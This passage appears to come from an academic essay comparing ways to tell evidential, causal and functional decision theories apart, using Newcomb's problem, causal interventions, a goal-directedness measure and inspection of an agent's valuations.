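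The theories also require different knowledge. An agent using EDT could learn what it needs by watching what happens to similar agents who choose each option. An agent using CDT would need something like a randomised trial in which the predictor couldn't foresee which option each agent would choose. An agent using FDT would need to know what would follow if every instance of its procedure gave a different output. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem", because nobody can yet say how an agent could learn this, even in principle.

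Ruth, Daniel and Victor have the same policy in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, so D̃ alone doesn't distinguish them. We have to see what their policies depend on. If the predictor replaces her simulation with an equally reliable questionnaire, only Victor changes his policy. If a drug removes the capacity for shame, only Daniel changes his. If the predictor decides to fill box B for everyone, whatever she predicts, Ruth and Victor take both boxes and Daniel still takes one. These experiments give much better evidence about why each of them one-boxes than the choice itself does.

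They don't exclude every redescription. U is the same variable in all three of MacDermott and colleagues' formulas, so we must already have separated utility from the rule before we draw the graphs. Someone could still move Ruth's use of evidence into U by describing outcomes finely enough. Kenton and colleagues also assume that the experimenter has a definite way to measure and set each variable, including the mechanisms. The agent must also have a chance to learn of a change and adapt to it. Otherwise Ruth might keep taking one box only because nobody had told her the predictor had changed.

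It also matters what we count as part of the agent. A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because it won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting once training ends. A program that learned to take one box in training and now does so whatever the predictor is like may have no decision theory of its own, even if its training process favoured the choices EDT recommends.

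### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use behaviour alone, but compare how well different goals predict it. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps us predict what the system will do. For each possible goal, they consider agents at every level of competence in pursuing it, each acting as randomly as that level allows. The goal's score is how much better the best-fitting agent predicts the observed behaviour than chance does.

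For example, suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of its behaviour has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score with two options.

The measure is a poor guide to decision theories for two reasons. First, a system always scores zero for a goal that its decision can't causally affect. Ruth therefore scores zero for the goal of having box B full, even though she leaves the thousand only because she hopes to find it full. Second, a system that always does as badly as possible at a goal scores as highly as one that always does as well as possible.

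Suppose we apply the measure to Ruth with money as the goal, using a causal model in which her act doesn't affect box B. Taking one box always leaves her $1,000 poorer than taking both, so she does as badly as she can and scores 0.69. A causal reasoner who takes both boxes also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. Ruth would then score −0.69, as if her goal were to have less money.

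These results assume that pursuing a goal means trying to have a certain causal effect. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that this view is common but not universal. We can use the measure to find out whether a goal predicts behaviour once we have settled how agents pursue goals, but we can't use it to determine whether Ruth is a causal reasoner who dislikes money or an EDT agent who likes it.

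### Inspecting the computation

If we could see the values an agent gives its options, we could often distinguish agents that make the same choice. At a reliability of 0.99, Ruth values one-boxing above two-boxing by $979,000. The difference is $499,500 for Victor, if he thinks he is equally likely to be real or simulated, and $500 for Daniel.

An agent with u\* would have the same values as Ruth, so we would also need to know where the values came from. If we lowered Ruth's estimate of the predictor's reliability and changed nothing else, her value for one-boxing would fall, whereas a stored number would stay the same. An agent that recalculated the number each time from the same conditional probabilities would be doing EDT's calculation, whatever we called the result.

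Reading a computation requires some way of translating physical states into numbers, so MacAskill's worry about the foreign calculator arises again. A state that we read as "likes money" might mean "dislikes money" if we also reversed our reading of the part that compares options. We can choose between these readings only by looking at what else the states do, such as whether getting money pleases the agent and makes it repeat what it did. This method is functionalist, so someone who rejects functionalism might not accept it.

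We could also change what the agent wants and see whether it still chooses in the same way. Suppose Ruth stops caring about money and cares only about planting trees. A predictor now offers her a thousand trees in one box and perhaps a million in the other. If she leaves the thousand the first time, but would take both boxes if the predictor had tossed a coin to decide whether to fill the second, then she is choosing in the same way with a new desire. If she takes both boxes until she has faced the problem many times, her earlier one-boxing probably depended on something she had learned about money.
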